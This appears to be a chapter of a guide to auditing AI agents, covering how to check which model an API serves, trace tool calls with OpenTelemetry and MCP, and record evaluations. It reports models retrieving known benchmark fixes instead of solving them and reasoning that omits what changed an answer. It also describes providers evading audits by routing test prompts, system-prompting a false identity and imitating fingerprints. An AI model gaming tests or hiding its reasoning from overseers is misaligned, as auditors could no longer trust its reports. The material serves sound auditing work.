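Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month, about three weeks after the first fault. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from viewing most of the failed conversations. The symptoms also varied by platform, so the reports didn't indicate a single cause. According to the status page *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes by 12 September. It closed the incident on the 17th.

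Suppose an auditor is looking at an answer from Sonnet 4 on 31 August 2025. The log correctly records the model as Sonnet 4. She can tell from the published dates that the request may have gone to the wrong servers, but even in the worst hour about five requests in six went to the right ones. She can't tell from the answer which servers produced it. She would need the request ID and Anthropic's own routing logs, if these still existed.

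### Hashes and signatures for open weights

If the insurer had run an open-weight model on its own machines, it could have kept a far more reliable record of the model by storing cryptographic hashes of its files. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single bit gives a different one. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, there is no known practical way to make a second file that matches a given code. Large models come as many files, so the usual approach is to list a hash for each one, including the files for the settings and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens.

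Nobody can tell from a hash alone where a file came from. An attacker who replaces the weights on a download page can replace the published hash too. The developer can guard against this by signing the list of hashes with a private key, so that anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key vouched for exactly these files, but not that the model is good or that the developer trained it as described.

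A hash of the weights also doesn't identify the software that runs them. That software sets the order of the arithmetic, groups requests, draws each token and formats the conversation. It can also quantise the weights while loading them, after somebody has checked the file. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to commercial services offering two small open models, and to copies of the same models on their own machines. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so should remove randomness. The services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly.

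A useful record for a self-hosted model includes hashes of the model files, the version and settings of the serving software, the numerical precision and the type of chip. The server should also log which files it loaded when it started, because a hash of a file on disk doesn't prove that the server used it. With a remote service, the customer can't hash the files and would need special hardware or cryptographic proof of inference to get the same assurance.

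### Comparing answers with chance

An auditor without access to the files can still compare answers. She sends a fixed set of prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to a reference she trusts. She then measures how much the two sets of answers differ and works out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a rule for how similar two answers are. The estimate is then

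D = A + B − 2C,

where A is the average similarity between two different reference answers, B is the same for two endpoint answers, and C is the average similarity between a reference answer and an endpoint answer. If both sets come from one model, C should be about as large as A and B, and D should be near zero.

Suppose the auditor sends the prompt "Complete in one word: the burst pipe soaked the" four times each to the reference and the endpoint. The reference returns *floor, floor, floor, carpet*, and the endpoint returns *carpet, carpet, carpet, floor*. Two answers have similarity 1 if they are the same word and 0 otherwise.

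The four reference answers make six pairs, of which three match, so A = 0.5. The same calculation for the other set of answers gives B = 0.5. Pairing each reference answer with each answer in the other set makes 16 pairs, of which six match, so C = 0.375. Therefore, D = A + B − 2C = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.25.

She uses a permutation test to judge whether 0.25 is large. If the same model produced all eight answers, all 70 ways of dividing them into two groups of four would be equally likely.

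| Times "floor" appears in the first group | Number of ways | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 36 | −0.33 |

D can fall below zero because it is an estimate from a small sample. In 34 of the 70 divisions D is at least 0.25, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 49% of the time. The change in the most common word from "floor" to "carpet" is therefore not evidence that the model changed. With 16 answers from each side in the same proportions, D would be 0.45 and the probability would be 1.2%, which is below the usual threshold of 5%. Real tests have far too many divisions to list, so the software shuffles the answers at random, perhaps a thousand times.

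### Which substitutions the tests miss

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this into a practical audit in *Model Equality Testing*. For longer answers, they counted the positions at which two answers had the same token, comparing only answers to the same prompt. Their main set-up used 25 prompts, each a Wikipedia excerpt for the model to continue, with about ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. In simulations with five open models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions, meaning it detected the change in about three cases out of four. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full 32-bit ones.

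They then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. The most expensive single audit cost $0.93. One of the flagged endpoints was about as far from Meta's own weights as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, would have been. A flag means only that the answers have a different distribution, and a watermark or a badly implemented setting could cause that as easily as a cheaper model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that none of the companies saw the results before publication.)

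Cai and colleagues tested the method against a provider trying to avoid detection and found it much less effective. On smaller models, the test detected 8-bit quantisation less than 20% of the time. On larger ones, it did no better than chance when the provider used the quantised version for only a fifth of requests. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were right about half the time on quantised versions, the same as guessing. Benchmarks didn't help much either, since a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model what it is works worst, because a provider can add a system prompt telling it to answer "LLaMA".

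*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) calls it full substitution when a service answers every request with one cheaper model, and mixed routing when it answers only some requests that way. Mixed routing is harder to detect, especially because honest services differ in temperature, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this situation in *API-TAIL*. The auditor runs the claimed model herself and calculates how surprising each returned answer is under it. Honest differences in settings tend to shift the whole batch, so she adjusts one temperature until the batch as a whole looks normal. She then counts the answers that still stand out, because a substitute leaves a few odd ones.

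One audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of trials. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations. The three exceptions all involved the previous release of the same model. When Qwen3.6-27B, served from the developer's own platform, stood in for Qwen3.8-27B and wrote long answers, the test missed it at least 93% of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of them. Endpoints with 4-bit weights also passed when answers were short. These misses matter to an auditor because an older release or a quantised copy is what a provider would use to save money unnoticed.

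The test can also fail an endpoint that serves the right model. An endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed in 79% to 99% of audits. The developer's own endpoint apparently penalizes repeated words, and it would have failed in 27% of audits with short answers if Mei and colleagues had not allowed for that penalty.

### Watching one endpoint over time

An auditor often has no trusted copy of the model to compare with, particularly when the model is closed, but can still compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. This takes very few resources and can reveal a change, but it can't establish which model the endpoint started with.

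For each token, a model computes a probability for every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back and recorded these values. The values vary even between identical requests, so the method compares their averages before and after a given moment. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

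Researchers used log probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, so most of these changes remain unexplained. It also needs an API that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

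A later method, described by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), needs only the text of a model's answers. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt nearly always gives the same first token, but a border input sometimes gives one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie. To find border inputs, the researchers sent random short inputs three times each and kept those that gave more than one answer. They then took 50 samples of each as a baseline, and later checks needed only three samples on each of five prompts. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They found no border inputs for more than a fifth of the 131 endpoints they searched.

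Daily checks on 53 endpoints over 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One matches a public notice by Together AI, which on 29 January 2026 redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who requested the full version number would still have received answers from a different model, and might never have known without reading the changelog or the model name in the response.

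A model's answers can change without the model getting worse. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime too, while the June version called nearly everything composite. The default guess had changed, but neither version was really checking whether a number was prime. The June programs failed mostly because that version put formatting marks around them, and the test did not check whether the code itself was correct.

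Their objection was right, because the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. But a change in behaviour can still break a product, such as one that runs the returned code without removing the marks. The study is also weak evidence of silent changes, since it compared two snapshots that OpenAI had openly released as different versions.

### Resold access

The worst mismatches so far come from resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. The team tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen questions with a database of known models and picks the closest. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest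 model was not the one advertised. At two of the services, the closest match for "GPT-5" was GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

The researchers also checked their tools on six endpoints they had built themselves, so they knew which model was running. LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions and model equality testing missed 18.67%. These results are decent, but the check covered only three kinds of substitution. A determined seller could hide a substitution better. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) describes GhostPrint, a technique that trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

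A reseller's model can pass an identity test and still perform differently from the official service. LLMmap identified the model at all three resellers as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions there, against 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. For closed models like this one, auditors have to use the official API as the reference, so they can detect a reseller serving a different model but can't verify that the official API is running the model named on its label.

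The main difficulty for the insurer's auditor is that testing "latest" in November gives her evidence only about the model served in November. To learn about March, she needs answers saved in March, either from fixed prompts that the insurer sent regularly or from its ordinary claims work. If the provider still offers the 15 January snapshot under its own name, she can compare the saved answers with new ones from that snapshot. A match would support the model name in the log for that period, within the limits of the test. It wouldn't establish which model proposed the rejection at 10:14:19, because all these methods need a batch of answers.

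## How is an agent's sequence of tool calls recorded?

On 9 March, the agent fetched a policy, searched the insurer's documents and proposed a rejection. Even if the auditor could be certain which model ran, she would still need to know what went into each step, what came back, and in what order. Engineers can record this in a trace. They built traces to follow one request through many computers, usually to find out why something was slow or broken, and later adapted them to agents. The format suits an auditor fairly well, but the default settings don't, because someone looking for a slow server rarely needs the text that a model read or the name of the person who allowed it to act.

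### Traces and spans

A trace consists of spans, each recording one step. A span has a name, its own identifier, the identifier of the whole trace, a start time, an end time, a status, and any number of named fields. Every span except the first also includes the identifier of its parent, the span for the step that caused it. Software can use these parent identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, even if the spans come from several computers and arrive out of order.

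OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* has an example from Copilot, the AI assistant in the VS Code editor. The top span covers the agent's whole run, and each model call and tool call is a child of that span, so a tool call is not nested under the model call that requested it. The tool-call identifier, a string that appears in both the model's output and the tool's span, links the two. Without it, the auditor has to work out from the times which model call led to which tool call. That is easy if the agent makes one call at a time but much harder if it runs five at once.

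A span's status can be "error", "OK" or unset, and most software leaves it unset when a step ends normally. A search that returns the wrong year's insurance terms still ends normally, so the most important span in the claims case would show no problem.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and other data about running software. Its semantic conventions standardize field names, so that different companies' programs record the same fact under the same name. The conventions for generative AI cover agent runs, model calls, document searches and tool calls. The levels below come from the April 2026 versions of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

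| Span | Required, some only when available | Recommended | Only if someone switches it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | Operation; provider; agent's ID, name and version; requested model | Reported model; response ID; sampling settings | Messages given to the model |
| Model call | Operation; provider; requested model; conversation ID | Reported model; response ID; sampling settings; token counts | Messages in and out; system prompt; tool definitions |
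| Tool call | Operation; type of error, if it failed | Tool's name, type and description; tool-call identifier | Arguments; result |

OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the requested model and the reported model, so an auditor can see both when the request used an alias. The provider field is less reliable. OpenTelemetry warns that it may not match the actual provider, since many companies offer their models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's.

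OpenTelemetry tells the makers of recording software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because this material is often large and sensitive. By default, the tool's span includes the tool-call identifier (where there is one), but the matching identifier on the model's side is inside the unrecorded output message, so the identifier can't be used to link the tool call to the model's request for it.

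A company that wants to record content can put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere with separate access rules and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends storing it elsewhere for production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data. In April it had not yet settled on a common way to write those references. For document searches, even in the optional field for results, OpenTelemetry asks only for each document's identifier and a relevance score. An insurer could turn on every option and still record a result only as "document 456, score 0.87", without the document's text or year.

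OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the full list of fields as of late November 2026, has no field for several things an auditor wants: a tool's version, the credential used for a call, the authority for an action, or a human approval. It has a field for a prompt's name but not its version. A company can add its own fields, but an outside auditor's software won't recognise them.

The conventions are also still changing, and their official status is "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company's blog, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field and a new layout for chat history. In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository, which had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. Someone searching a year of traces may have to look for the same fact under two names,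 so it helps to store the version of the conventions with each trace.

Support also varied by product. In May 2026, Copilot in VS Code exported full traces, OpenAI's Codex exported log events and metrics, and Claude Code exported traces only as a beta feature.

### A trace of the rejected claim

Here is the insurer's run as a trace, leaving out the model calls that came before each tool call.

| Span | Parent | Step | Start | End | Status |
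|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Agent run | 10:14:02 | 10:31:49 | Unset |
| B | A | Fetch policy | 10:14:05 | 10:14:06 | Unset |
| C | A | Search documents | 10:14:07 | 10:14:10 | Error: timeout |
| D | A | Search documents again | 10:14:11 | 10:14:12 | Unset |
| E | A | Propose rejection | 10:14:19 | 10:14:20 | Unset |
| F | E | Human approval | 10:14:20 | 10:31:47 | Unset |
| G | F | Send letter | 10:31:48 | 10:31:49 | Unset |

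The next table holds the details of each step. Most are content that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default or fields that the insurer had to add.

| Span | Tool definition | Arguments | Result | Credential | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, 10:14:05 | fetch_policy, version 5 | Policy number | Customer insured under the 2025 terms | Agent's read-only account | Release approval of 5 February and waiver of 24 February |
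| C, 10:14:07 | search_documents, version 12 | "burst pipe exclusion"; year 2025 | None | Agent's read-only account | As for B |
| D, 10:14:11 | search_documents, version 12 | "burst pipe exclusion"; no year | Full text of clause 7.3, 2024 terms | Agent's read-only account | As for B |
| E, 10:14:19 | propose_rejection, version 3 | €6,200; reason, citing clause 7.3 | Proposal placed in an adjuster's queue | Agent's claims account, which can't send letters | As for B |
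| F, 10:14:20 | None; a person's step | Text and documents on the adjuster's screen | Approved | Adjuster's staff login | Adjuster's role in the claims rules |
| G, 10:31:48 | None; the harness calls the letter service | Text of the letter; address | Letter number | Letter service account | Approval in span F |

The agent first searched for the 2025 terms, but the search timed out. The model then wrote a new call with the same search words but no year, and the index returned a clause from 2024. The event list earlier in the case included only the successful search, so a reader could see the wrong clause but not that the model had dropped the year after the first search failed.

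A harness can also retry a failed call by itself, normally with the same arguments. A trace should show whether the harness or the model retried, since only the model would have rewritten the request. A new tool-call identifier is a good sign that the model retried.

Span F lasts 17 minutes and 27 seconds, but the claim may have been waiting in the queue for 16 of those minutes. To show that the adjuster really reviewed the proposal, the insurer would need to know when the adjuster opened it and what was on the screen. If the screen gave the text of clause 7.3 without its year, the adjuster had little chance of spotting the mistake.

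"Version 12" of the search tool is incomplete as well. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues want three things pinned to fixed versions for each operation: the code that carries it out, the interface that the agent reads, and any outside software it uses. They argue for this in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026), where the aim is physics calculations that others can reproduce, but it applies just as well to insurance. Version 12 covers the interface. The index build of 1 March, in the configuration record, covers part of the rest. (A remote tool's owner can change its definition between two runs, so the harness should save the definition itself and not only a number.)

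### If only the tool names survive

Suppose the insurer had kept only the rejection letter and the names of the tools the agent called, in order. The auditor would see "fetch policy, search documents, search documents, propose rejection", which looks like careful work, especially since the agent searched twice. The default OpenTelemetry fields would improve this record, but less than one might hope.

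| Audit question | Letter and tool names only | OpenTelemetry defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Was the customer insured, and under which terms? | No answer, unless the letter repeats it | No answer; the policy lookup ended without an error |
| Which year's clause did the model read? | The letter cites clause 7.3, not the year | No answer |
| Why did the agent search twice? | No answer | The first search timed out; the lost year is invisible |
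| Did the tool's description mention a year filter? | No answer | Perhaps, since the description is a recommended field |
| Did a person approve before the letter went out? | No answer | Only if the insurer added a span for approvals |
| Whose credential did the agent use, and who allowed the action? | No answer | No field for either |

The last two rows are about permission. In *The Agent Runtime Has to Become Inspectable* (2026), Zinner describes a compliance office that asks who approved an agent's action, and an engineer whose complete trace of model and tool calls doesn't show it. This is an illustration in a newsletter with a bot as co-author, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but the list of fields confirms that the gap exists. Without a record of who approved an action, any rule about approvals is undecidable in the sense of Nian and colleagues.

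### Where to capture the calls

A company can record tool calls at five places, and each gives a different part of the story.

| Place | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own output | The answer, and the model's account of its steps | Steps the model leaves out or misreports |
| Harness | Context, tool definitions, calls, results, retries, approvals | What happens inside a remote tool, or inside a script that the agent starts |
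| Model or tool gateway | Requests and replies that pass through it, with model names, times and token counts | Local tools, memory, and any call that goes around it |
| Tool's server | The operation the tool really carried out, and the credential used | The rest of the run and the reason for the call |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, network connections | Events on other computers, and often the purpose of an action |

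The harness is the best single place to record tool calls, because it assembles the context and passes on every call. Hagar (2026) built TRACE, the auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, on an open-source harness called Pi. TRACE logs the system prompt, the complete context before each model call, and the request exactly as the harness sends it. It also logs all tool definitions and calls, each memory from selection to insertion, and changes to files. The agent cannot access the logging component. By default, Pi loads instruction files and extensions that happen to be on the computer. Hagar turned this off and had TRACE record whatever each session did load. A company that leaves such a feature on should also record what it loads, since a forgotten file can change an agent's instructions.

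The exact request sent to the model is worth keeping alongside the tool's original definition, because harnesses translate between formats and the model may have read something slightly different. Menzo and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic represent tool definitions, arguments and call identifiers differently.

A gateway is a server through which a company sends all its requests to models or tools. It provides one consistent record for many agents without changes to each of them. Wang, whose employer sells a gateway, acknowledges that gateways can't replace recording in the harness, because planning, document searches and local tools may never pass through them.

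*AgentSight* (2025) records an agent's activity at the level of the operating system using eBPF, a technique for running small, safety-checked programs inside the system's core. It reads the agent's encrypted traffic where it enters or leaves the program, while the text is still readable, and combines it with system calls, the requests that programs make to open files or start other programs. This is most useful for agents that write and run code. The harness may record only that the agent ran a script, while the operating system can show that the script opened a folder of customer files and contacted an unknown server. *AgentSight* would add little for the claims agent, which uses four fixed tools, because most of the work happens on other computers and the auditor would have to pick a policy lookup out of thousands of low-level events.

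An insurer would benefit from combining the harness's trace with the logs of the tools that change something, such as the letter service. If the harness recorded one letter and the letter service recorded two, someone should find out why the records differ.

### Passing identifiers from one system to another

Two logs are easy to combine only if they share an identifier. The usual way to share one is Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). When the harness calls a tool on another computer, it adds a short string called "traceparent" to the request. The string contains the trace's identifier, the identifier of the harness's current span, and a flag for whether the caller is recording. The tool's server opens its own span with the same trace identifier and makes the harness's span its parent. If the server then queries a database, it passes on the trace identifier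 with its own span's identifier. Anyone with access to all the spans can then assemble them into one tree.

Agents increasingly use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program inside the harness acts as the client, and each server offers a list of tools and runs them on request. MCP's main software libraries had close to half a billion downloads a month when Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a new version on 28 July. Each request carries the trace string in a part called "_meta". MCP made this an official convention because traces would have broken if developers had chosen different names for the field.

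The July version of the protocol removes sessions. In earlier versions, client and server opened a session, and with remote servers its identifier could link the calls. Now each request carries its protocol version and should name the client, so an auditor can more easily understand a single request on its own, but nothing in the protocol groups the requests from one run. A trace identifier can group them if the harness sends one. Tool names now also appear in the header of each web request, so a gateway can log them without reading the contents.

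Two other changes, listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), could mislead someone who counts requests. If a connection breaks while the client is waiting for a result, the client must send the request again under a new identifier, even though the server may already have carried out the first one. Two requests to send a letter could therefore mean one letter or two, and an auditor could only find out which from the letter service's own log. When a tool needs a confirmation from the user, the server returns a request for input and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached, so one confirmed action looks like two calls. The project also removed an identifier that linked some confirmations to their outcome, so servers that need this link must now create it themselves.

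The chain breaks in several places:

- Nobody has switched recording on. Kludex (2026) added spans to MCP's Python library in March, but the library records none of them until a developer sets up OpenTelemetry.
- The server ignores the string. An add-on from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, connects the server's spans to the client's only if both run in the same process. It does so by altering private parts of version 1 of the Python library. Version 2 passes the identifiers on by itself.
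- The server belongs to another company. It may start a new trace for outside requests, and even if it keeps the identifier, its spans stay in its own storage.
- A person carries the task across. If the adjuster had approved the claim by email, the approval would have no trace identifier unless someone copied it in.

The problem is the same when one agent hands work to another. In *Meta Field Propagation Conventions*, Cole proposed that the Agent Client Protocol, which connects programs such as code editors to agents, should pass trace identifiers the way MCP does. If the second agent accepts the identifiers, its run becomes a branch of the first agent's tree. Otherwise the first agent's trace contains the request and the reply but none of the second agent's steps.

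To trace tool calls across companies, an auditor needs both a shared identifier and permission to see the other company's log. The insurer can log request IDs and agree in its contract with the other company how long both keep their logs and who may see them. A trace identifier helps the auditor find related entries but doesn't establish who sent a request, because any program can copy the identifier into its own requests.

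Credentials are better evidence of who acted if each party has its own. The security guidance in Model Context Protocol (2025) forbids servers from accepting an access token (a digital pass) issued for a different service and forwarding it. One reason is that the server then can't distinguish between its clients in its audit trail.

### Provenance graphs

A trace is organised by time and by which step called which, but sometimes the auditor's question is about data. After finding that the agent used the 2024 terms for one customer, she will want to know how many other letters depend on the same document. To answer this from separate traces, she has to search all of them.

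A provenance graph records such dependencies directly. W3C's 2013 PROV standard has three basic classes: entities, which are pieces of data; activities, which use and produce them; and agents, the people or software responsible. In the claims case, clause 7.3 is an entity that a model call used when it produced the proposed rejection. The approval used that proposal, and the letter followed from the approval. A program can find the other affected customers by following the links from the 2024 terms to every letter that depended on them.

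*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the PROV standard to workflows that AI agents steer. Earlier extensions of PROV to software agents predate today's AI agents and lack concepts for them. *ContextNest* (2026) focuses on the documents behind a single interaction, including who wrote them and whether anyone has tampered with them since.

In these graphs, a link such as "the model call used clause 7.3" means only that the clause was in the model's context. The graph would look the same if the clause had no effect and the model rejected the claim because of an old note in its memory.

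### What full tracing costs

Few measurements of the overhead of recording have been published. *AgentSight* reports that its recording slowed agents down by less than 3%, which hardly matters for a claim that waits 17 minutes for a person. OpenTelemetry gives high storage costs as one reason to leave content out, but provides no figures.

A rough calculation shows why storage can become a problem, and how to avoid it. Each model call receives the whole context so far. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, saving every context in full takes

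k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens.

If a harness saves the full context for every model call, a run of 200 steps with 2,000 tokens each takes 40.2 million tokens, or about 160 megabytes at four bytes per token. But the steps produce only 400,000 tokens of new text, about 1.6 megabytes. The harness can instead save each message once and list which messages were in the context for each model call. At 32 bytes per reference, the lists add about 0.6 megabytes. An auditor can still rebuild each context exactly, as long as the harness also saves any summary that replaced older messages.

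According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry stopped recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search.

Engineers often save money by keeping only a sample of traces, such as one in a hundred. This works well for measuring average speed, but it rarely helps in a dispute about one customer, because that customer's trace was probably discarded. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow a separate component to store content whether or not the trace is sampled. An insurer could sample routine status questions and keep every run that ends in a rejection.

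### Why recorded reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but providers commonly hide this text or return only a summary, so the auditor often can't read it even though it seems to be exactly what she is looking for. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, so the trace could omit the reasoning but still show that the model generated 1,800 tokens of it before proposing the rejection.

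The full text might not give the real reason either. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%, so someone reading only the reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer. Both models are now old, and the rates will differ for newer ones. Models can also solve problems without writing down any steps, because they do a great deal of calculation inside the network for each token.

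Recorded reasoning can still show an auditor where to look. If the claims model wrote that it found no 2025 terms and would use the 2024 terms, the auditor would know to look at spans C and D, which she can check independently of that reasoning.

Controlled comparisons are much better evidence of cause. Hagar gave six models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, kept the search results fixed, and changed only the notes in the agent's memory. Over 3,000 trials, a note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points. The insurer's agent had two notes from the customer's earlier claim in its memory. Someone would have to run the claim many times with them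 and many times without to learn whether the notes mattered.

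## How should an evaluation be recorded so that others can check it?

The insurer released its agent based on one test on 2 February, in which the agent agreed with human adjusters on 94% of 600 past claims. To check that figure, the auditor needs to know how the insurer chose the claims, which tools the agent had, and how the insurer counted runs that crashed. These details are part of the evaluation protocol, the full set of choices that determine how an evaluator runs and scores a test. If two scores come from different protocols, the protocols alone may explain the difference between them.

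*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is joint guidance that nine countries and the European Union issued in July through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends keeping full logs along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all protocol settings, since the logs may make no sense later without these details. For the insurer's test, a full entry might look like this.

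| Part of the protocol | Entry for the test of 2 February |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Past household claims, version 6; 612 claims, 12 excluded for missing photographs; list of claim numbers |
| Tuning | Prompt adjusted on 1,500 other claims; this was the only final run |
| Model and sampling | Snapshot of 15 January; temperature 0.2; medium reasoning effort |
| Prompt format | System prompt version 40; claim file inserted as plain text |
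| Harness and tools | Version 3.8; four tools, working on a copy of the policy database; no internet access |
| Limits | 10 minutes, 60,000 tokens and 4 gigabytes of memory per claim |
| Attempts | One per claim |
| Grader | Script that compares the agent's decision with the adjuster's, version 2; no model as judge |
| Failed runs | Retried once, then counted as disagreement; 5 claims |

Evaluators can easily forget to record how they tuned the agent. If the insurer had rewritten its prompt until the agent did well on these 600 claims, the 94% result would overstate how well it handles new claims. The International Network considers tuning on the test items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best out of a model. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping the rest for the final test.

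### Which tasks count

When OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test built from real bug reports, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, says this was because of trouble with the test infrastructure. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477, or 70%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 missing problems it would solve, and that range is wider than many gaps between competing models.

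The name of a dataset doesn't always identify the items used in an evaluation. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran fourteen tests from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and compared their results item by item with the official ones. For one test, they followed the official recipe but had no items in common to compare, because the software that prepares the data had changed the order of the rows and the recipe had picked different examples. A list of item identifiers would have revealed this at once.

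Test items can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder programming test, are broken. When maintainers repair or remove such tasks, scores on the old and new versions are no longer comparable.

The rule for failed runs matters most when the model did not cause the failures. In a comparison of companies that serve open models, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. For its public results, it normally keeps retrying until no errors remain. Both rules are reasonable, but the first makes a model on an overloaded server look less capable. In the official HELM records for the model Pythia, the answers to one reasoning test were empty and scored zero. When Batzner and colleagues ran the model themselves, it gave real answers, though most were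 wrong.

### Prompts, harnesses and tools

Even a simple test can be run in different ways. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found that they gave models different instructions and had default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. In Epoch AI's own trials, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss had average scores of 74% to 80% across various prompts and temperatures. With so few questions, this spread could be due to chance.

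The answer format can change how two models compare. OpenAI's report on o3 gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. In the harder format that the test's makers recommend, where the model has to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses this case to show how an easier format may hide progress.

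For agents, the harness has a larger effect than the prompt alone. (Evaluation papers usually call an agent's harness its "scaffold" and use "evaluation harness" for the separate software that hands out tasks and scores results.) According to Epoch AI, changing the harness changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A fixed adjustment can't correct for this, because a harness that helps one model may hurt another. Batzner and colleagues report that in a test of reproducing scientific papers, switching to Claude Code substantially raised accuracy for one version of Claude Opus and lowered it for another.

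The interface used to reach a model can affect its score. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on a customer-service test differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that imitates OpenAI's. In Epoch AI's trials, one cloud provider never received the reasoning effort that the evaluators had set, so low, medium and high effort gave the same performance. A log of the requested setting would therefore have been an inaccurate record of the run.

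An agent's tools include everything it can reach, whether or not the evaluator intended it to. Cursor, which sells a programming agent, found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked the project's later history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. An evaluator who records the tool only as "command line" leaves out the access to history and the internet that raised these scores by 14 to 21 points.

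### Memory, time and tokens

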